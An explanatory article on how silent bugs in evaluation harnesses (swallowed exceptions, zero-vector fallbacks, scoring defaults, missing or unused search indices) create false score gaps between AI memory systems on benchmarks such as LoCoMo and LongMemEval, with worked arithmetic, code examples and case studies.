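# Evaluation harness bugs that look like differences between AI memory systems

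## What a memory evaluation runs, and how a fault becomes a score gap

A memory system is software that stores text from past conversations or documents and later returns relevant parts to a language model. Developers add one when an assistant has to recall what a user said months ago, or when the full record is too long or too expensive for the model to reread at every turn. The makers of the many competing systems compare them by asking each one the same test questions and reporting the percentage it answers correctly.

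That percentage comes from the harness, the code that runs an evaluation from loading the data to computing the final score. Some bugs in the harness are silent failures, in which the program keeps running and produces normal-looking output. When a silent failure affects one system but not another, the results table shows a difference that comes from the harness rather than the systems. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for AI agents, describes the same confusion, in which "a change in the apparatus is read as a change in the agent".

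### One question, from conversation to score

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, one of two benchmarks that come up often in this field. It has 10 long conversations, each between two named speakers and spread over as many as 32 dated sessions. Language models wrote the dialogues and human annotators corrected them. There are 1,986 questions, with labels marking the turns that contain each answer. Of these, 446 are adversarial questions, which are meant to trick the model into answering something the conversation cannot settle. The right response is to say that it cannot be settled. Evaluators usually drop these and score the other 1,540.

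*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. In the S version, a history runs to about 115,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to the question. The Oracle version keeps only the sessions that hold the evidence. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) points out that no failure on Oracle can be a retrieval failure, because every needed fact is already in the prompt. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 87.0% on Oracle and 60.6% on S when it read the chats directly, without a memory system.

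In one LoCoMo conversation, Melanie tells her friend Caroline that she ran a charity race "last Saturday". Suppose the session is dated 25 May 2023 and the test question asks when the race took place.

The run begins with ingestion, in which the harness reads the conversation from the dataset file and passes it to the memory system in turns or whole sessions, ideally with the speaker's name and the session date attached. Some systems store the turns word for word. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes one that has a language model extract short facts from each pair of messages, then decide for each fact whether to add it, update or delete an older one, or do nothing. Next, an embedding model turns every stored item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system then organizes the embeddings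 into an index, a data structure that makes the stored items quick to search.

The system receives the question only at this point. It embeds the question too, searches the index and returns the k best matches, where k is often 5 or 10. The harness puts the matches and the question into a prompt, and an answering model writes a reply. If the prompt includes both Melanie's remark and the session date, the reply should be 20 May 2023. A language model acting as a judge (an LLM judge) then marks the reply right or wrong against a reference answer. Maharana and colleagues had used F1, which measures word overlap with the reference, but overlap is a poor guide to factual accuracy. Chhikara and colleagues give the example of "Alice is born in July", which scores well against a reference answer giving her birth month as March. Finally, the harness averages the marks over all the questions.

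### Which stages the systems share

Memory systems do not have a common interface. Mem0 has calls to add, search, update and delete individual records, while Hindsight has a "reflect" call that returns a written response instead of stored text. Each system therefore needs its own adapter, the part of the harness that connects it to the common test. In *HEAMS*, a framework for such comparisons, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their results characterize each third-party system through its adapter, and that the adapter's design shapes the result.

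*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) clearly separates the memory system from the shared harness. A system has to support two calls, one that inserts a record and one that takes a question and returns context. The system handles ingestion, embedding, indexing and retrieval behind those calls. For every system, the harness then cuts the returned context to 200,000 tokens, gives it to the same fixed answering model and scores the reply in the same way.

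Other harnesses divide the work between harness and memory system differently. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) tested eight memory and retrieval systems on questions about scientific papers, using thin adapters and, for most systems, a shared answering model. Cognee and Prism wrote their own answers with the models they call internally, so a fault in answering, or just a weaker model, would look like a weakness in their memory. By contrast, the arms in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026), meaning the conditions under comparison, such as one system, or one system with its memory switched off, share one store of conversation turns, one answering model and one judge. This leaves little room for adapter faults, but the published methods then run as adaptations rather than as their makers released them.

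A fault in a shared stage tends to affect every system. Errors in LoCoMo's answer key, for example, give all systems the same wrong references. A fault in one adapter affects only that system and creates a score gap. But a fault in a shared stage can also affect systems unequally. In the uncapped runs by Sheverev and colleagues, Mem0 returned about 6,000 characters per question, while Graphiti, which passed along whole papers, returned about 2.6 million. A shared line of code that cut the context too short would have ruined Graphiti's context but left Mem0's intact.

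### Retrieval recall and answer accuracy

A harness can take measurements at two points on this path. Retrieval recall measures what the memory returned, and recall@k is the share of the labelled evidence that appears among the top k items. End-to-end accuracy measures whether the final answer is correct. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages, often on the same benchmark. The memory system MemPalace is best known for a figure of 96.6% on LongMemEval. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) identifies this as the most generous kind of recall, which counts a question as a success if at least one of five returned results contains the answer session. No language model answered any questions to produce the figure. The strict counterpart in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, complete evidence recall, requires every labelled record to be returned.

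Higher recall often adds little accuracy. When Maharana and colleagues raised the number of retrieved turns from 5 to 50, recall on LoCoMo rose from 56.7% to 82.7%, but answer F1 rose only from 38.8 to 40.5. In one configuration, Wu, Wang and colleagues found that going from 5 to 10 retrieved sessions raised recall from 64% to 81% while GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may handle long context better, but papers from 2026 still show a similar pattern. *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (2026) reports better evidence recall on LoCoMo from a graph-based memory but no supported difference in overall answer F1. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of the errors across Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory, though that benchmark targets the misuse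 of memories and so probably has more of these errors than most.

Accuracy can also exceed recall. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports 71.8% accuracy on LoCoMo at 65.1% recall, and reports that models answered 12–20% of questions correctly when retrieval missed every labelled session. Important facts recur across a conversation, and the labels do not list every place they appear.

Recording both recall and accuracy helps find faults, because an empty index lowers recall and usually accuracy too, while a broken answering prompt leaves recall unchanged.

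### The arithmetic of a partial fault

A fault that wiped out every answer would be hard to miss. The troublesome ones hit some of the questions. Let s be the score a system would get from a correct harness, f the share of questions the fault hits, and b the score on those questions. Then

observed score = (1 − f)s + f·b

and the system loses f(s − b). The formula assumes that the affected questions are of average difficulty. If a fault strikes only questions about dates, the loss depends on the system's true score on date questions.

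Often b is the no-memory score, which the answering model gets when it receives nothing from memory. This score varies a good deal between benchmarks. On LongMemEval-V2, GPT-5.4-mini scored 4.5% with no context and 86.3% with hand-picked evidence. The base model of Sheverev and colleagues scored 2.64 out of 10 without retrieval, partly because the test papers are public and may have been in its training data. A fault that returns the wrong text instead of no text can give a different b.

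In an invented example, two arms run the same memory system, with s = 75% and b = 25%. The first arm's adapter works, and the arm scores 75%. The second arm's adapter loses the stored text for 20% of the questions, so that arm scores 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65%. On LoCoMo, failing to load two of the 10 conversations would cause the same loss if the questions were spread evenly across them. The table shows the effect of smaller faults on the same invented system, with 1,540 questions.

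| Share of questions hit (f) | Questions hit | Observed score | Gap to the sound arm | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31 | 74.0% | 1.0 points | 0.6 |
| 5% | 77 | 72.5% | 2.5 points | 1.6 |
| 10% | 154 | 70.0% | 5.0 points | 3.1 |
| 20% | 308 | 65.0% | 10.0 points | 6.1 |

Published differences between systems are often in the upper half of that table. Chhikara and colleagues reported overall LoCoMo scores of 65.99% for the memory platform Zep, 66.88% for Mem0 and 68.44% for Mem0's graph version. With the invented values of s and b, a fault affecting about 75 questions would be enough to produce the 2.45-point difference between Zep and Mem0's graph version. This calculation is not evidence that such a fault occurred.

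By the same formula, if f and b are the same in both arms, a true difference of s₁ − s₂ shrinks to (1 − f)(s₁ − s₂). Such a fault does not create a gap when the two systems' true scores are equal.

### Why a significance test does not help

The last column of the table treats the questions as independent samples. For the 10-point gap, the standard error of the difference is √(0.75 × 0.25/1540 + 0.65 × 0.35/1540), or about 1.6 points. The gap is therefore roughly six standard errors, and researchers commonly accept two. It would easily pass an ordinary significance test, even though the two memory systems are identical.

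A significance test measures sampling noise, which is the chance variation from which questions ended up in the benchmark. The calculation doesn't consider why an answer was wrong, so a bug can produce a significant result as readily as a real effect. If one arm's adapter is broken, the two arms would differ again on a fresh set of questions, and the test is right in the limited sense that the gap isn't just sampling noise.

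More careful statistics do not change this. Sheverev and colleagues used a paired bootstrap: they resampled their questions 10,000 times, recomputed the difference between two systems on each sample, and checked whether the middle 95% of the results excluded zero. The method suits its purpose, but it reuses the judge's existing scores, so if one arm had received empty context, it would still produce a normal-looking interval around a wrong number. Pairing can even make a false gap look more significant. If the two invented arms agreed on every question the fault didn't affect, comparing them question by question would put the gap at more than eleven standard errors.

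Treating LoCoMo's questions as independent is a generous assumption, because each conversation carries about 154 of the scored questions. Allowing for this clustering would widen the error bars, perhaps a lot, but the adapter would still be broken. LongMemEval-S asks only one question per history, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) describes. The small ± figures in some results tables leave out sampling error. For example, Chhikara and colleagues report ±0.15 points for Mem0, which reflects only the noise between ten runs over the same questions. The sampling error on 1,540 questions at that score is about 1.2 points.

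### Faults that raise the score

The formula allows b to equal or exceed s. Thirty of LongMemEval's 500 questions ask about things the user never mentioned, and the correct answer is "I don't know". An arm that retrieved nothing, and so declined every question, would get all thirty right and score 6% overall.

LoCoMo's adversarial questions behave similarly. GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 on them fell from 34.8 to 14.8 when Maharana and colleagues extended its context from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, so a fault that truncated the context would have improved that part of the score. Apart from any effect on difficulty, dropping the category removes the questions on which an empty retrieval scores well.

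A bug can also raise the score on an ordinary question. On one question in the scientific benchmark, Theoria, the authors' own system, scored 9.5 out of 10 with a retrieval target of 30,000 characters but 4.5 with 50,000. The extra text included a neighbouring paper, and the answering model confused the two papers. A bug that capped retrieval at 30,000 characters would have raised the score on this question from 4.5 to 9.5.

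Scoring code can bias scores in the same direction. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go out of date, reports that a harness for machine-learning research tasks recorded every script failure as a success because of a mismatch between its Python and Go halves. In the formula, b was 100%, so each further failure raised the score.

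## Errors that are caught and replaced by default values

The false successes that *Position* reports came from a parameter's default value. The harness was written in two languages, and the default in one half masked the verdict that the other half had computed. Evaluation code is full of defaults, and many of them are fallbacks, which the program uses when a step fails. A memory harness needs plenty of fallbacks because it sends thousands of requests to remote models, and some fail.

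### From a refused request to a wrong answer

The Python code below is invented, but it follows a common pattern.

```python
def embed(text):
    try:
        return client.embed(text)     # ask the provider for an embedding
    except Exception:
        return [0.0] * 1024           # fallback: a vector of zeros

def search(question, k=10):
    try:
        return index.search(embed(question), k)
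    except Exception:
        return []                     # fallback: no results
```

Python runs the lines under `try` and, if one of them raises an exception (Python's signal for an error), jumps to the lines under `except`. An `except Exception` clause catches almost every kind of error, including rate limits, where the provider refuses a request because too many have arrived in a short time (HTTP status 429), and rejected parameters, such as a setting the model doesn't support (usually status 400). The first function turns both into a vector of zeros. The second turns any search failure, including a missing index, into an empty list, which is also what a working search returns when nothing in memory matches. This is called swallowing an error, and it makes a failed request look the same as a memory miss to the rest of the program.

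Suppose the rate limit strikes during ingestion, just as the adapter stores Melanie's remark about the charity race. The text goes into the store with a zero vector beside it. Most systems rank stored items by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of the item. For a zero vector, the formula gives 0/0. Some libraries return NaN ("not a number"), while others add a tiny constant to the denominator and return 0. Either way, Melanie's remark will rarely rank in the top k, because other texts from the conversation usually have positive similarities to a question about it.

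If the search ranks by Euclidean distance and all valid embeddings have length 1, two valid embeddings are √(2 − 2c) apart, where c is their cosine similarity. A zero vector is exactly 1 away from each of them. The zero vector therefore outranks any valid item whose similarity to the question is below 0.5, and the same few items with zero vectors can appear in the results for many questions.

The error can also occur when the harness embeds the question. Every stored item then has a similarity of zero, and the database returns an arbitrary k of them, perhaps the first k it stored. That context has a normal length and contains real conversation, so someone glancing at the logs won't notice the problem. If the system discards matches below a minimum similarity, the context is empty instead.

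In each case the answering model probably never receives the remark. It replies that the conversation doesn't give the date of the race, and the judge rightly marks the reply wrong. The results file records a zero that looks the same as one from a real retrieval failure.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, gives a rough idea of how much these errors can lower scores. Its bug was a misplaced filter rather than an exception, but most searches likewise returned no memories. After the fix, scores rose from 0.018 to 0.150 on LoCoMo and from 0.286 to 0.417 on LongMemEval. Each benchmark had only 10 to 12 questions, so the sizes of these changes are very uncertain.

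Even if all arms share this code, a system that embeds every extracted fact sends far more requests than one that embeds whole sessions, so it will hit the rate limit more often. So will an arm that runs at a busy hour.

Some released software has behaved this way too. Glama's *SQLite-vec Embedding Fixes*, the change notes for an open-source memory service, describes an embedding function that now raises an exception where it used to return a zero vector. The Solr search extension for TYPO3, a content management system, instead omits the vector when an embedding fails. TYPO3's *Appendix* on known issues warns that indexing continues but searches can't find the affected documents. The search server's status still looks fine, although one component logs "Could not vectorise".

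### Why programmers write fallbacks

A scored LoCoMo run has 1,540 questions, and each needs at least three requests: one to embed the question, one to answer it and one to judge the answer. That makes at least 4,620 requests, not counting ingestion. If one request in a thousand fails at random, a harness that stops at the first error has about a 1% chance (0.999⁴⁶²⁰) of finishing the run.

Failures are routine in real runs. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), which describes a harness for evaluating AI agents, reports 414 failures in its own pipeline. A provider's content policy blocked the request in 53% of them, and in another 45% the reply was malformed JSON that the harness could not parse.

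Products have an even better reason to use fallbacks, since a user would surely prefer keyword search results to an error message. *Embeddings Provider Failures*, a set of unofficial notes on the AI assistant OpenClaw, describes one such fallback. When the embedding service fails, OpenClaw's memory search retries with growing pauses, then switches to keyword search if no provider is available. In an evaluation, though, the same fallback replaces the system under test with a different one partway through the run. *MemStrata* (2026), which reports results for a memory system on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, does not allow the code to substitute a keyword match for a missing vector at the stage that selects candidate memories.

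### Retrying without hiding a permanent failure

Retries help with errors that go away by themselves. A rate limit or an overloaded server (status 500 to 503) may clear within seconds, but a rejected parameter will fail in the same way every time. The embedding function can treat the two differently:

```python
TRANSIENT = {429, 500, 502, 503}

def embed(text, attempts=5):
    for n in range(attempts):
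        try:
            return client.embed(text)
        except APIError as error:
            last_try = (n == attempts - 1)
            if error.status not in TRANSIENT or last_try:
                raise                          # pass the error on
            time.sleep(2 ** n + random.random())
```

The pauses last about 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, plus a random amount so that parallel workers don't all retry at once. Timeouts often have no status code, so they would need a separate line of code. If the function can't get a real embedding, it raises an error instead of returning a made-up vector.

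The cap on attempts matters because some providers also send a 429 status code when an account has run out of credit, and waiting won't fix that. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited the code of 50 repositories that evaluate or train language models and agents, and found that OpenAI's Evals library retries some failures with no limit.

An error on one question still should not stop the whole run. The harness can catch the error at the question level, store its message with the question, leave the score blank and continue. An empty list then means only that a search worked and found nothing. After the run, the operator can rerun the questions with blank scores. Counting the successful calls to each component would reveal many of the failures that the harness missed.

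*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a memory evaluation with rules of this kind. If the agent searches its memory, the record of the run must contain at least one successful result, and a question on which every attempt failed can still be retried. The harness records timeouts, embedding failures and retrieval errors as infrastructure failures rather than as the model's mistakes. The harness in *Human-on-the-Bridge* also logs such events separately from the score, and it retries or re-routes failed judging requests. Re-routing is also a fallback, and if it sends a request to a different judge model, that model may be more or less strict. The results should therefore record which model gave each score.

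### When every call fails

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, 2026) reports the most complete failure on record. It describes a memory library that extracts short lessons from an agent's past runs and gives them to the agent on later tasks. The team tested the library mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment and other apps.

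Evaluators often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero to make repeated runs more alike. One GPT-5-class model rejected that setting with HTTP 400. The harness caught the error without reporting it and recorded every task as failed after exactly one model call, so the run finished with a plausible log. Retrying would not have helped because the request was invalid.

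If the team had used that run to compare the agent with and without memory, both arms would have failed every task and the memory would have appeared to have no effect. In a comparison of models, this one would have appeared unable to do any of the tasks. Someone would probably question a score of zero, and the number of calls would also look wrong, since another model in the study took about 18 steps per task. The same fault would be much harder to notice if it were in one branch of the code and affected a tenth of the tasks.

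Another failure in the same project raised no exception but did produce a misleading result. In CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, one code path never called the function that writes to memory, so the store never grew beyond its initial contents. A 50-task evaluation found no statistically significant effect of memory on the pass rate or the number of steps, but with the write path broken, this was weak evidence about whether memory helps. After repairing the write path, Jayaram and colleagues ran AppWorld on CUGA with the model GLM-5.3-Flash. Memory raised task completion from 87.8% to 93.2%, and both runs with memory beat both runs without it. With GPT-4.1 the gain was only 1.4 points, which is within the noise. The team reports that silent failures took up more calendar time than any modeling problem, and now advises others to "fail loudly" on any exception in a task.

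A sensible fallback can be just as damaging. The UCLA-led study *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (Son, Han et al., 2026) used a reranker, a model that re-sorts the initial search results by relevance. Requests to it returned status 404, meaning that nothing exists at that address, and the code kept the existing order.

Returning the original ranking is a reasonable way to handle one failed reranker request. When all the requests fail, an arm labelled "with reranker" is identical to the arm without one. It still returns the right number of real, mostly relevant items, so a check for empty results would pass. Comparing the two arms would show a difference near zero, which a reader would take to mean that reranking doesn't help.

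Son and colleagues found three more components that did nothing, and describe the degradation in each as "total, permanent and indistinguishable from success". One was the memory they had set out to test. It stored traces of earlier reasoning, but no other part of the program read them, so both arms of all their earlier comparisons had run without memory.

### A parser error that raised the score

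The fallback removed something useful in the IBM and UCLA cases, but in Weft, a memory system one developer built for coding sessions, the fallback was better than the feature it replaced. The developer describes this in *My Memory System Cheated To Beat LongMemEval Until I Fixed It*.

Weft was supposed to classify each input with a language model and then store short extracted facts, called beliefs. The classifier, a Claude model, returned JSON wrapped in a code fence (lines of backticks). The parser accepted only bare JSON, so it raised an exception, and the fallback stored the whole session, around 12,000 characters, as one memory. This happened on every long input.

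With the bug, Weft scored 69.0% on the Oracle version of LongMemEval. A one-line fix lowered the score to 43.6%. The table gives both results by question type, along with the score after a later redesign.

| Question type | With the bug | After the fix | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant said (one session) | 87.5% | 16.1% | 98.2% |
| What the user said (one session) | 85.7% | 67.1% | 97.1% |
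| User's preferences (one session) | 66.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Several sessions | 60.2% | 45.9% | 87.2% |
| Updated facts | 73.1% | 64.1% | 87.2% |
| Dates and time spans | 59.4% | 32.3% | 87.2% |
| All 500 questions | 69.0% | 43.6% | 89.2% |

The fault helped because most LongMemEval question types require knowing who said something, when, or in what words. A belief such as "user prefers Sony cameras" omits all three, while the whole session keeps them. The Oracle version also has only one to five sessions per question, all of them relevant, so a stored session was very likely to contain the answer. A list of beliefs about the user includes little of what the assistant said, and the biggest drop was on questions about that, where correct answers fell from 49 to 9 out of 56.

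In the formula for a partial fault, f was close to 1 and b was about 25 points higher than s. The 69.0% fairly measured a system that stores whole sessions, but nobody had meant to test that system. If the developer had compared Weft with a second system that week, the table would have shown a score for fact extraction that came from storing whole sessions without extracting any facts.

The redesign stores each conversation turn separately, with its speaker and date, and finds turns by hybrid retrieval, which combines embedding similarity with keyword matching. For a question about the time between two events, it searches for each event separately. It scored 89.2% on Oracle and 83.7% on a sample of 251 questions from the harder S version.

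Weft already had a store for individual turns at the time of the first run, but the developer hadn't thought to connect it to the benchmark adapter, so even the 43.6% partly reflects how the adapter was set up. These are one developer's own runs, and the code was still private when the post appeared. But a 25-point fall on 500 questions is about eight standard errors, which is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions.

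### Defaults in the scoring code

When a reference answer or a mark is missing, scoring code needs a default, which can make the score too high or too low. AutoMem, an open-source memory system, had a scorer with one fault of each kind, as its creator Jack Arturo explains in *We Found Bugs in Our Own Benchmarks (The Real Numbers Are Better)* (2026).

The fault that inflated scores affected LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions (category 5). These have no ordinary reference answer, so the scorer used an empty string instead. It then checked whether each reply contained that string, which every text does, so AutoMem got 100% on the category whatever it replied. With GPT-4o as the judge, it later got 427 right (95.74%). The fault had therefore raised AutoMem's score by only 19 questions, or about one point on the full benchmark. It would have added more than 22 points to the score of a system that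 invented an answer to every adversarial question.

The fault that lowered scores affected questions about time. The scorer looked for dates in the question instead of the reference answer. A question that asks when something happened rarely contains the date, so the scorer had nothing to match correct replies against and marked them wrong. Correcting this raised the category's score from 22.2% to 92.06%, or 58 of 63 questions, with no change to the memory system. Arturo had believed that time was AutoMem's weakest category, and a developer who trusted the first score might have spent weeks improving a part that already worked.

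AutoMem reported a corrected headline figure of 89.27% and claimed a lead of about one point over CORE, a competing system for which it quoted 88.24%. The 89.27% is 208 correct answers out of 233, from only two of LoCoMo's ten conversations, and its standard error is about two points, which is larger than the claimed lead. On the full set, which includes the adversarial questions, AutoMem's figure is 87.56%, or 1,739 of 1,986. Without those questions, it is 85.2%, or 1,312 of 1,540, which is three points below the figure AutoMem quoted for CORE.

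In May 2026 AutoMem added an editor's note describing the post's numbers as historical. AutoMem has since published a figure of 84.74%, which it says covers all ten conversations.

Missing grades can mislead in the same way as missing answers. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found an example on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. In one of its benchmarks, agents change flight bookings for simulated customers, and the grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. The leaderboard's general-purpose agent often closed conversations in a way that didn't count as a formal ending. Only 51% of its attempts were graded, compared with 98% for an agent written for the benchmark, and the harness stored the ungraded attempts as failures.

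The general-purpose agent trailed by 13 points across nine models on the 41 tasks that involve the booking database. When Liu regraded the saved attempts by the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent, the scores tied. Much of the correction comes from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because the database should stay unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33, a smaller gain that can't come from inaction. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error within five weeks and added a warning, but did not change the published scores.

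Liu also found a swallowed error in the program that re-scores saved runs for τ²-bench, another benchmark for customer-service agents. The program misread the type of four files and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. Each call to a missing tool returned a "not found" message, and the program printed a warning and continued. The scores for those four files were 59 to 82 points too low.

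### How common silent failures are

Individual cases don't show how often this happens. Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) provide one of the few counts in *LogicHunter*. They built a tool that generates valid but extreme inputs for software frameworks and checks whether the results match the intended behavior. They ran it on LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three Python frameworks for building AI agents. It found 40 previously unknown bugs, of which the frameworks' developers had confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Of the 40, only 8 raised an unexpected exception and 32 were silent.

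Eight of the bugs were in components for memory, retrieval or storage. One allowed duplicates into LlamaIndex's graph store, which holds facts as links between entities. The code stored each fact as a list but used a tuple to check whether it was already there. Python never treats a list and a tuple as equal, so the check never found a duplicate. Repeated facts can crowd out other results.

The figure of 32 out of 40 is not a reliable estimate of the share of silent bugs in these frameworks, let alone in memory harnesses. Long and colleagues designed the tool to expose silent failures. They also counted only previously unknown bugs, and users tend to report crashes quickly, so undiscovered bugs are probably silent more often than bugs in general. The method is also less suited to bugs that depend on live web services or the contents of a database, where rate limits and failed embeddings occur.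 Silent bugs don't always involve a swallowed exception, as the duplicate check shows.

For *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked instead from bug reports, collecting 255 bugs that appear only when a model gives a particular kind of response and the surrounding code handles it badly, as happened with Weft's fenced JSON. Of these, 108 (42%) were silent and 71 were crashes. Of the 47 LangChain bugs, 5 were silent and 37 were crashes. A bug entered the sample only if someone noticed it and, usually, several people discussed it. This favors crashes, so the true share of silent bugs at this boundary may well be higher than 42%. Neither sample measures how many published comparisons contain such a fault.

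### Scoring questions that failed

Even a harness that records every error properly has to decide how failed questions count. It can score them as zero, drop them from the average or run them again. Masters and colleagues found that none of their 50 repositories reports the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score. By their classification, 11 absorb failures into the score, 31 drop them without a visible count, and 9 log them somewhere else. (One repository appears twice because two parts of it behave differently.)

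Even widely used tools handle failures differently. When the evaluation library lighteval runs out of retries on some requests, it produces an empty response and scores it as zero. The testing tool promptfoo gives zero when it can't parse the judge's output. Ragas, a library for evaluating retrieval systems, marks a failed item as "not a number" and averages the rest, so its denominator shrinks without notice. The same replies could therefore score lower with a tool that counts failures as zero than with one that drops them.

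Son and colleagues measured how much this choice can matter. They compared their agent system with and without its memory of earlier reasoning on eight datasets of about 100 questions each. The table gives the effect of memory on accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, under two conventions. They left the combined dataset in the last row out of the overall figure because its questions overlap with those in other datasets.

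| Comparison | Failures with memory | Failures without memory | Effect if failures score zero | Effect if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets together | 7 | 23 | +0.015 | +0.003 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 1 | 11 | +0.090 | +0.023 |
| LongBench, combined set | 1 | 17 | +0.071 | −0.006 |

Most of the imbalance came from one kind of failure, in which the controlling program stopped after three attempts, which happened 20 times without memory and once with it. On GPQA, memory led by a net nine questions out of 100 when failures scored zero. Dropping every question on which either arm had produced no answer reduced the lead to about two.

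In the combined set, the failures in the arm without memory came from a server outage and did not reflect the system's ability. The outage kept the last 17 questions of that arm from reaching the pipeline. If the team had included this set in the overall figure, the 95% interval would have run from +0.001 to +0.065, and the paper would have reported a marginally significant benefit of memory that was due entirely to the outage.

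The right convention depends on what failed. If a memory system crashes on a long conversation, its users get no answer, so zero is fair. Dropping the question would reward the system for crashing on the hardest material. If the provider or the harness failed, zero penalizes the system for a failure it didn't cause, and the best remedy is to rerun the question. Often the record doesn't show which of them failed. The logs showed no cause for the 20 give-ups, and the arm with memory had always run first, so Son and colleagues couldn't tell whether the missing memory, the order or the time of day was responsible. They used zero as their main convention and published both results.

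Recent memory papers differ in how they score failures. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) treats failed requests and invalid judge labels on LoCoMo as unresolved rather than wrong. *MemStrata* keeps all 500 LongMemEval questions in the denominator. In a hypothetical run with 450 correct answers, 40 wrong answers and 10 failures, the score is 90.0% if failures count as wrong and 91.8% if they are excluded.

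When rerunning isn't possible, a reader who knows the number of failures can still calculate the range of possible scores. A complete run would have scored between 90.0% (if all 10 missing answers were wrong) and 92.0% (if all were right). If another system's score falls inside that range, the ranking of the two systems depends on the missing answers.

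## Search indices that are missing, empty or unsuitable

A harness that records every error can still miss a bad index, because searching an empty or badly built index usually raises no error. The database returns too few items, or none, and the run continues. If an index is missing altogether, searches may become slow, fail or run without their keyword component, depending on the database.

### When PostgreSQL has no vector index

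Some memory systems store their embeddings in PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, using an extension called pgvector. Without an index, pgvector compares the question's embedding with every stored embedding and sorts the results. This exact search finds all the closest matches, so forgetting the index doesn't lower accuracy. It does slow searches down, which matters if the comparison reports latency (the time per search), though on a small table the scan may be faster than an index.

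A database can also have a vector index and not use it. *Benchmarking vector indexes* (Patlan, 2026) describes a harness that the database company Percona built to compare vector search in several databases. One database silently fell back to a full scan when the index was for cosine distance and the query used straight-line distance. Another did a full scan whenever a query requested more than about a quarter of the table. In the results, a full scan looks like an index tuned for accuracy over speed. The harness therefore runs EXPLAIN, which prints the database's plan for a query, and checks that the plan includes the index's name.

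pgvector's `<=>` operator measures cosine distance and needs an index created with the option `vector_cosine_ops`, as DigitalOcean's *Best Practices for PostgreSQL Vector Search* explains. If an adapter converts distance to similarity and sorts by `1 - (embedding <=> question)` in descending order, the ranking is the same, but pgvector's documentation lists this form among the queries that can't use an index. pgvector can store ordinary vectors of up to 16,000 numbers but can index them only up to 2,000. If a setup script tries to index embeddings of 3,072 numbers and suppresses the error, every later search is a full scan.

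Long embeddings can slow PostgreSQL down in another way. An embedding of 1,536 numbers takes 4 × 1,536 + 8 = 6,152 bytes, which is large enough that PostgreSQL moves it out of the main table into separate storage. Patlan warns that every distance comparison then needs an extra fetch, unless the operator sets the column's storage to PLAIN. Someone who leaves out that one line of setup code may conclude that PostgreSQL's vector search is slow.

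Loading times are just as easy to distort. Percona's first harness sent each row in its own transaction and loaded 88 rows per second. With 500 rows per transaction, the same database loaded 373 rows per second. Another database loaded 18 times as many rows per second when it built its index in one pass at the end instead of updating it after every row. A comparison of loading speeds should therefore state how each system built its index.

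### When the database requires an index

In Neo4j, a graph database, a keyword query has to name the full-text index it searches, as Neo4j's *Full-text search index* explains, and the query fails if no index has that name. On Neo4j's old forum, li3zhang reported in *Fulltext index is randomly dropped; how to persist?* that an index kept disappearing minutes or days after it was created. A query that had previously worked then failed with the error "There is no such fulltext schema index". A wrong name causes the same error. Peter, in *how to fix create node index error in neo4j*, got it in 2023 when he queried `FTS_Person_fullName` but had named his index `FTS_Person_Company_fullName`. If the adapter catches the exception and returns an empty list, either problem looks as if the memory system found nothing.

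This matters for Graphiti, Zep's open-source graph memory, which often runs on Neo4j. Its standard search combines embeddings with BM25 keyword matching. Zep's *Quick Start* tells developers to call `build_indices_and_constraints()` once, before using anything else in Graphiti.

The source code of Graphiti's Neo4j driver, also from Zep, partly guards against missing indices by scheduling the index-building call when a program creates the driver. But the driver doesn't wait for the call to finish, and it skips the call if Python's event loop, which runs asynchronous tasks, hasn't started yet. A setup script that creates the driver before the event loop starts and never makes the call explicitly could therefore end up without indices. When a query fails, the driver logs the error and raises it again, so an empty result would have to come from a fallback in the code that calls the driver, such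 as the adapter.

Zep's *Graphiti* can also run on Amazon Neptune, another graph database, where it uses a separate OpenSearch service for keyword search. That service could be empty or unreachable while the graph itself works normally.

If a Neo4j full-text index doesn't exist yet when the questions run, the operator can create it and rerun them without repeating the ingestion. According to Neo4j's *Indexes to support full-text search*, a new full-text index includes the data already in the store.

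### Hybrid retrieval without its keyword half

A memory system can run without its keyword search component and not raise an error. In Sheverev and colleagues' comparison on scientific papers, Mem0 was supposed to combine embedding search with BM25 keyword search, which required a package called fastembed. The package wasn't installed, so Mem0 printed a warning during ingestion and continued with embeddings alone. Only when the team reinstalled the package did they learn that an entire phase of the experiments had run without keyword search. A check for empty results would have missed the problem, because the embedding search still worked.

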